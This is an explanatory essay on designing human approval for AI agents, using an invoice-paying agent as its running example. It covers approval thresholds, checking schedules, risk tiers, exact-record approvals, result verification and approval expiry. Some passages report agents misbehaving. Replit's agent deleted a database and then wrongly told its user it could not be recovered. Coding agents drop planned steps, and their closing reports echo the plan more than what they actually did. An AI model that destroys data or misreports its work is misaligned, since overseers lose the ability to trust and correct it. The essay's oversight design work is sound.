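The rule is a simple use of expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this approach to software assistants. Its experimental program, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

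The same method could help the firm's agent decide whether to pay a bill early to get a discount. The values here are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Owner wants to pay early | Owner doesn't want to pay early |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay without asking** | 1 | 0 |
| **Ask** | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Do nothing** | 0.5 | 1 |

If p is the probability that she wants to pay early, paying without asking is worth p, asking is worth 0.9, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.5p. So the agent should do nothing if p is below 20%, ask if p is between 20% and 90%, and pay without asking if p is above 90%.

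The thresholds depend on how busy the owner is. If an interruption would be more disruptive, asking might be worth only 0.8, and the agent should then ask only between 40% and 80%. It could also wait for a better moment. Horvitz found that people took longer to read long messages before they were ready for help with scheduling, so LookOut waited longer to offer help when the message was longer.

These values hold only if the owner answers correctly. If she approves everything by habit, asking about a payment she doesn't want is worth almost nothing, because the payment goes out anyway.

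*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents built on language models. The agent weighs how much an answer would improve its decision against the user's effort in answering. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. Its largest advantage, 1.36 points of utility, came when answering took a lot of effort. However, the questions were about what the user wanted, and answering them takes a different kind of attention from spotting a fraud.

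### The cost to other requests

Each extra approval request can make the reviewer catch fewer problems in all the others, so an agent that judges each request on its own asks too often.

Suppose the bookkeeper reviews 20 risky payments a day, each with an expected loss of 10, and catches half of the harmful ones. Each request costs 1, so the reviews have a net benefit of 20 × (5 − 1) = 80 a day. The firm then adds 40 smaller payments, each with an expected loss of 3, and her catch rate falls to 40%. Reviewing a smaller payment now saves 1.2, so each new request still seems worth its cost. But the daily net benefit falls from 80 to 20 × (4 − 1) + 40 × (1.2 − 1) = 68.

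One response is to limit the number of requests. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) studies agents with an interruption budget, which caps how many times they may ask for clarification or confirmation during a task. Within that cap, the agent should maximise its task reward minus a penalty for taking up the user's attention, and the penalty is larger for questions with little expected value. The cap covers only questions that the agent chooses to ask. Applying the cap to required approvals would be dangerous, because harmless requests could use up the budget and a fraudulent payment could then go through without review.

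*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the timing of an interruption affects the results of a task, and that people need time to recover from a badly timed one. An agent with several questions could therefore save them for a natural break if none is urgent.

### Errors that the agent can redo

If an agent copies an invoice into the wrong row of a spreadsheet, the mistake costs mainly time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out how often a person should check this kind of work. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks and found that most followed the same pattern:

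1. **Confirm.** The person checks whether the result so far is right.
2. **Diagnose.** If it isn't, she goes through the steps in order until she finds the first error.
3. **Correct.** She tells the agent what went wrong.
4. **Redo.** The agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

Frequent checks take up time even when nothing is wrong. With infrequent checks, she has more steps to search after an error, and the agent has more work to redo. The model finds the schedule with the lowest expected time, using this formula:

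T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + the sum, over each step m from i + 1 to j, of E(m) × [D(m) + F + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

T(i, j) is the expected time to finish when every step up to i is known to be right and the next check comes after step j. The other terms are:

- **C** is the time needed to confirm the result.
- **P** is the probability that all the steps from i + 1 to j are right.
- **V(j)** is the expected time to finish from step j with the best choice of later checks. It is zero after the last step.
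- **E(m)** is the probability that the first error is at step m.
- **D(m)** is the time needed to inspect the steps from i + 1 to m.
- **F** is the time needed to explain the correction.
- **R(m, j)** is the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j.

At each check, the person always spends time confirming. If everything is right, the agent continues from step j. If the first error is at step m, the person finds and corrects it, the agent redoes the work, and both continue from the last good step, m − 1. The formula is recursive because the time from one check onward depends on the best schedule after it. A program can solve it by working backwards from the end of the task.

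Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, which the agent gets right with probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The example leaves out F because someone has to correct every error under any schedule. If nothing goes wrong, the best schedule has checks after steps 2 and 5. With this schedule, checking and repairs take about 7.5 units on average, compared with 9.0 for a check after every step and 9.7 for a single check at the end.

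Suppose the agent gets step 2 wrong. With a check after step 2, the person spends one unit confirming and two inspecting, and the agent spends one redoing the step, for a total of four. With a check only at the end, the agent has to redo steps 2 to 5, and the total is seven. After the repair, the next check moves to after step 3.

### Does checking partway save time?

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with checks at the calculated points and once with a check only at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them.

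Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

The study probably overstates the saving for ordinary use. Both versions of each task contained an error, but at the study's assumed success rates, about a third of runs would have none. In a run without errors, intermediate checks only add time. Newer agents also make fewer mistakes. In one calculation for a 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, but only one check, at the end, when it got 99% right.

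The experiment never compared the calculated schedule to checking after every step or at other points. But in simulations, the best schedule with randomly placed checks used as many checks as the calculated one and took only slightly longer, so a firm could probably get most of the benefit by choosing a sensible number of checks.

The model also assumes that a person who checks always recognises an error. But in the researchers' first study, people missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. If the bookkeeper misses half of the errors, an intermediate check saves less time and may give her false confidence in the earlier steps.

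The model's biggest limit is its assumption that the agent can undo its mistakes by redoing the work. Redoing a payment doesn't bring back money that went to the wrong account. Under the model, checking a reliable payment agent only once, at the end, might save time, but by then any misdirected money would be gone. Zhou and colleagues recommend studying compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems to be.

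### One plan approval or several action approvals?

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's browser agent of the same name. The agent proposes a plan in ordinary language, which the user can edit, and begins only when the user accepts it. If it needs a new plan partway through, it asks the user for approval again.

During the work, an "action guard" decides which actions also need approval. Developers label each type of action in advance:

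- **Always irreversible**, such as uploading a file. The agent asks the user.
- **Never irreversible**, such as scrolling down a page. The action runs.
- **Maybe irreversible**, such as clicking a button. A language model looks at the particular action and decides whether the user needs to approve it.

The last group is necessary because a click can open a menu or buy a plane ticket. But the model's judgement is also a weak point, since the user never sees an action that the model misclassifies as harmless.

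Twelve people tried the system on everyday tasks. They often edited the plan to add their own preferences, and several wanted approval requests for payments or emails. Six thought a request before adding an item to a shopping cart was unnecessary. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan after asking for the change themselves. A few preferred more requests than were strictly needed. These are opinions from a short session, so they don't show which requests prevented harm.

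With the invoice agent, the bookkeeper could likewise approve the plan once and then be asked to approve only payments to new accounts or above a set amount. In a month with eleven payments, two of them to new accounts, she would make three decisions instead of the twelve needed to approve the plan and every payment.

Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, has moved away from this combination. According to the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, manual approval in the older side panel starts with a plan listing the websites the agent will use. The agent asks again before it leaves the plan or does something sensitive, such as downloading a file. The newer panel has no plan approval, and by default it reviews actions automatically. Neither version lets the agent make purchases, even with the user's permission.

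### Sorting actions by risk

Estimating the chance of harm for every action would be impractical, so most systems sort actions into groups. The most useful questions are whether anyone can undo the action, how far its effects reach, and how much the firm could lose.

A set of university lecture slides, UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, sorts actions into five tiers, from reading files to destroying data. The invoice agent's actions could be sorted in a similar way:

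| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Reach | Possible loss | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Nothing to undo | The agent only | Very small | Run |
| Edit a draft payment list | Yes | The agent's own files | Small | Run and keep the old version |
| Mark a bill as disputed in the shared ledger | Yes | Other staff | Small | Run and notify them |
| Pay 300 to an account the firm has used before | Rarely | One supplier | 300 | Run under a standing permission |
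| Pay 4,800 to a new account | Rarely | Someone outside the firm | 4,800 | Ask the bookkeeper |
| Delete all supplier records | Not without a backup | The whole firm | Very large | Ask two people |

The tier depends on the circumstances as well as the type of action. Deleting a file matters little if there is a recent backup. A limit on value should apply to the total paid to a supplier as well as to each payment.

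IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists unusual behaviour as another reason to ask for approval, such as when an agent opens a database outside its job or picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. It also suggests letting users set their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

The method for deciding which actions need approval must be hard to manipulate. AWS recommends fixed rules that consider the type of action and signals such as its frequency and the time of day. It allows a language model's output only as an extra input that fixed rules then check, because hidden text could mislead the model too. Magentic-UI doesn't meet this standard because it uses a model to judge uncertain actions, but the model can handle cases that no rule covers.

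The sources differ on small, reversible changes. AWS's baseline requires one reviewer even for low-risk changes to data, while UT Austin's slides let an agent edit its own working files freely. The looser rule seems better when the agent keeps the old version, because it saves the reviewer's attention.

An agent that asks for approval only before irreversible actions could ask very rarely in some kinds of work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real sessions with coding agents. Of the 355,942 actions, 1,148 (0.3%), or about one for every five sessions, matched a list of irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. However, the list didn't cover every dangerous action, and an agent that pays invoices would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

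### Limits on standing permissions

Standing permissions can remove more approval requests, but they should be narrow. AWS advises tying each permission to a specific command, set of values or resource, and making it easy to review and withdraw. High-risk actions should either not qualify or need fresh confirmation at regular intervals. "Pay this supplier's monthly bill of up to 300 into this account" would follow that advice, but "pay any supplier" would be too broad.

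Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, which IMDA presents as a case study, sets different time limits on permission for different actions. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy can still ask again if a later command looks riskier than the one the user allowed. For instance, a user who allowed a command that downloads a page of documentation must approve the new version if the agent adds an instruction that writes an unexpected file to the computer.

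### Tying the approval to what runs

An agent can do something different from what a person approved, so the approval has to apply to one exact action. The lecture slides from UT Austin describe a process that the firm could use for a payment:

1. **Prepare a record.** The agent writes down exactly what it intends to do, without doing it. The record includes the payee, account, amount and date, and the conditions that must hold, such as that the invoice is still unpaid.
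2. **Validate it.** The verifier checks the record against the firm's rules.
3. **Approve that record.** The bookkeeper reads it and approves. The software stores her approval with a digest, a short code calculated from the record's contents. Changing even one figure would produce a different code.
4. **Confirm that nothing has changed.** Just before payment, the software calculates the code again and compares the two. It also checks that the conditions still hold.
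5. **Execute.** The software sends the payment and marks the approval as used.
6. **Keep a receipt.** It records who approved the payment, which checks it repeated, the bank's reference number and what actually happened.

An instruction such as "pay this month's invoices" can't serve as the approved record, because the agent would still have to choose the amounts and accounts. The approval screen must also show the exact record being approved, or the bookkeeper could read one account number while the code protected another.

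The receipt should come from the bank and the firm's own systems, because an agent's account of its work may be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, told the user that the database it had deleted could not be recovered, but a restore worked.

### Checking the result as well

An agent can run exactly the command that was approved and still produce an unexpected result. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to mark invoice 4711 as paid. The database runs the approved command, but a hidden automatic rule also adds a notification that nobody approved.

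Their system, EffectMatch, starts with a list of the changes that the approval allows. Where the database permits it, EffectMatch runs the command provisionally, so that nothing becomes permanent yet, and compares the actual changes with the list. There are three possible results:

- **Exact:** the changes match the list, and EffectMatch makes them permanent.
- **Diverged:** something is missing, extra or different, and EffectMatch cancels all the changes.
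- **Indeterminate:** it can't establish everything that changed, so the agent may not treat the action as a success.

A bank transfer is harder, because the firm can't run it provisionally and then take it back. If the bank's reply gets lost, EffectMatch stops the later steps and doesn't automatically resend the payment. It also marks an approval as used before the action starts, so a crash halfway through can't leave a valid approval for a second payment.

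On 206 public business tasks, EffectMatch allowed every correct run and blocked every incorrect change the researchers introduced. In a stricter test, they wrote down the approved results for 12 tasks before the agent acted, and EffectMatch rejected all 39 combinations of task and fault. The researchers planted these faults in systems they had set up for monitoring. A firm would also need a complete list of acceptable changes. If the bookkeeper forgot that marking an invoice as paid normally sends the supplier a receipt, EffectMatch would raise a false alarm.

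### Which changes need a new approval?

Zhang and colleagues cancel an approval if the target, value, plan version or relevant state of the system changes. This is the safest policy, but it could produce many requests about changes that don't matter to the reviewer. The firm could instead repeat the automated check after any change and ask the bookkeeper again only when the change affects what she approved:

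| Change after approval | New automated check? | New approval? |
|---|---|---|
| The payee, account or amount changes | Yes | Yes |
| The invoice file changes | Yes | Yes |
| The plan gains an outside effect, such as an email to a customer | Yes | Yes |
| The agent reads two files in a different order | Yes | No, if the payments stay the same |
| The firm changes its rules | Yes | Yes, if a result changes from pass to unknown |
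| The firm blocks the supplier | Yes, and the payment should fail | Only for a new proposal |
| The approval expires, or the agent has already used it | Yes | Yes |

When a person requests a change, whether they must approve the plan again depends on who writes the new version. If the bookkeeper types 480 in place of 4,800, she has already decided on the exact amount, so a new automated check is enough. If she writes "reduce this to the agreed price" and the agent fills in the number, she needs to see the result. This rule would avoid some of the repeated approvals that Magentic-UI's users disliked.

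If the bank's reply is lost, the agent should look up the payment, as in the repaired invoice plan, before asking anyone for permission to retry.

### How long should an approval last?

The example approval in UT Austin's slides expires after 15 minutes and can be used only once. The final check before execution can catch changes that the software can detect, such as a blocked supplier, but an expiry time also protects against changes that it can't. Suppose the owner approves the office chair payment on Monday, and the chairs arrive broken on Tuesday. If the agent tries to pay on Friday, every recorded detail still matches, but the owner would no longer approve the payment.

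Fifteen minutes would be too short for a payment that the owner schedules days ahead. She could instead approve the exact payment date, and the firm could let her cancel until then. For larger amounts, the agent could ask again on that date. A sensible expiry time depends on how quickly the relevant facts change and how much the firm could lose.

If an approval expires and nobody is available, the action should wait. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default when the agent can't reach a supervisor, or when it attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers. The agent can still prepare the next request, explaining why it stopped and the current state of the payment, so the reviewer doesn't have to start again.

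### Agents that abandon their plans

Agents often leave out steps they said they would take. In a September 2026 analysis of real developers' work, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared stated plans with recorded actions in 2,646 coding sessions and found that agents dropped 27.7% of the planned steps on average.

Dropping planned steps had no detectable link with whether developers later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). An agent may have a good reason to depart from its plan, such as finding that a file it meant to edit is already correct.

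These results don't show how often agents break plans that people have approved. Many of the plans were passing remarks about what the agent would do next, and a language model extracted them. In a hand-checked sample, about 19% of the extracted steps weren't in the text. The comparison also used only six types of action, so an agent that planned to edit one file but edited another could still count as following its plan. Later corrections to code are also a poor measure of harm such as a leaked password.

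The agents' closing reports would be little help in finding departures from a plan. They mentioned only about one action in eleven, and when an agent departed further from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the recorded actions. Part of that pattern comes from the scoring method, which can't rate a report as closer to the plan than to the record if the agent carried out every planned step in order.

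In at least half of the sessions, the recorded actions did not match about a third or more of the plan in the planned order. Requiring approval for every departure would therefore interrupt most sessions, usually over changes with no sign of harm. But skipping a step that protects the firm should stop the work. The invoice agent can continue if it skips a second reading of a file, but if it skips matching an invoice to an order, the software should block the payment until the agent completes the match or a person with the authority to waive it approves the exception.
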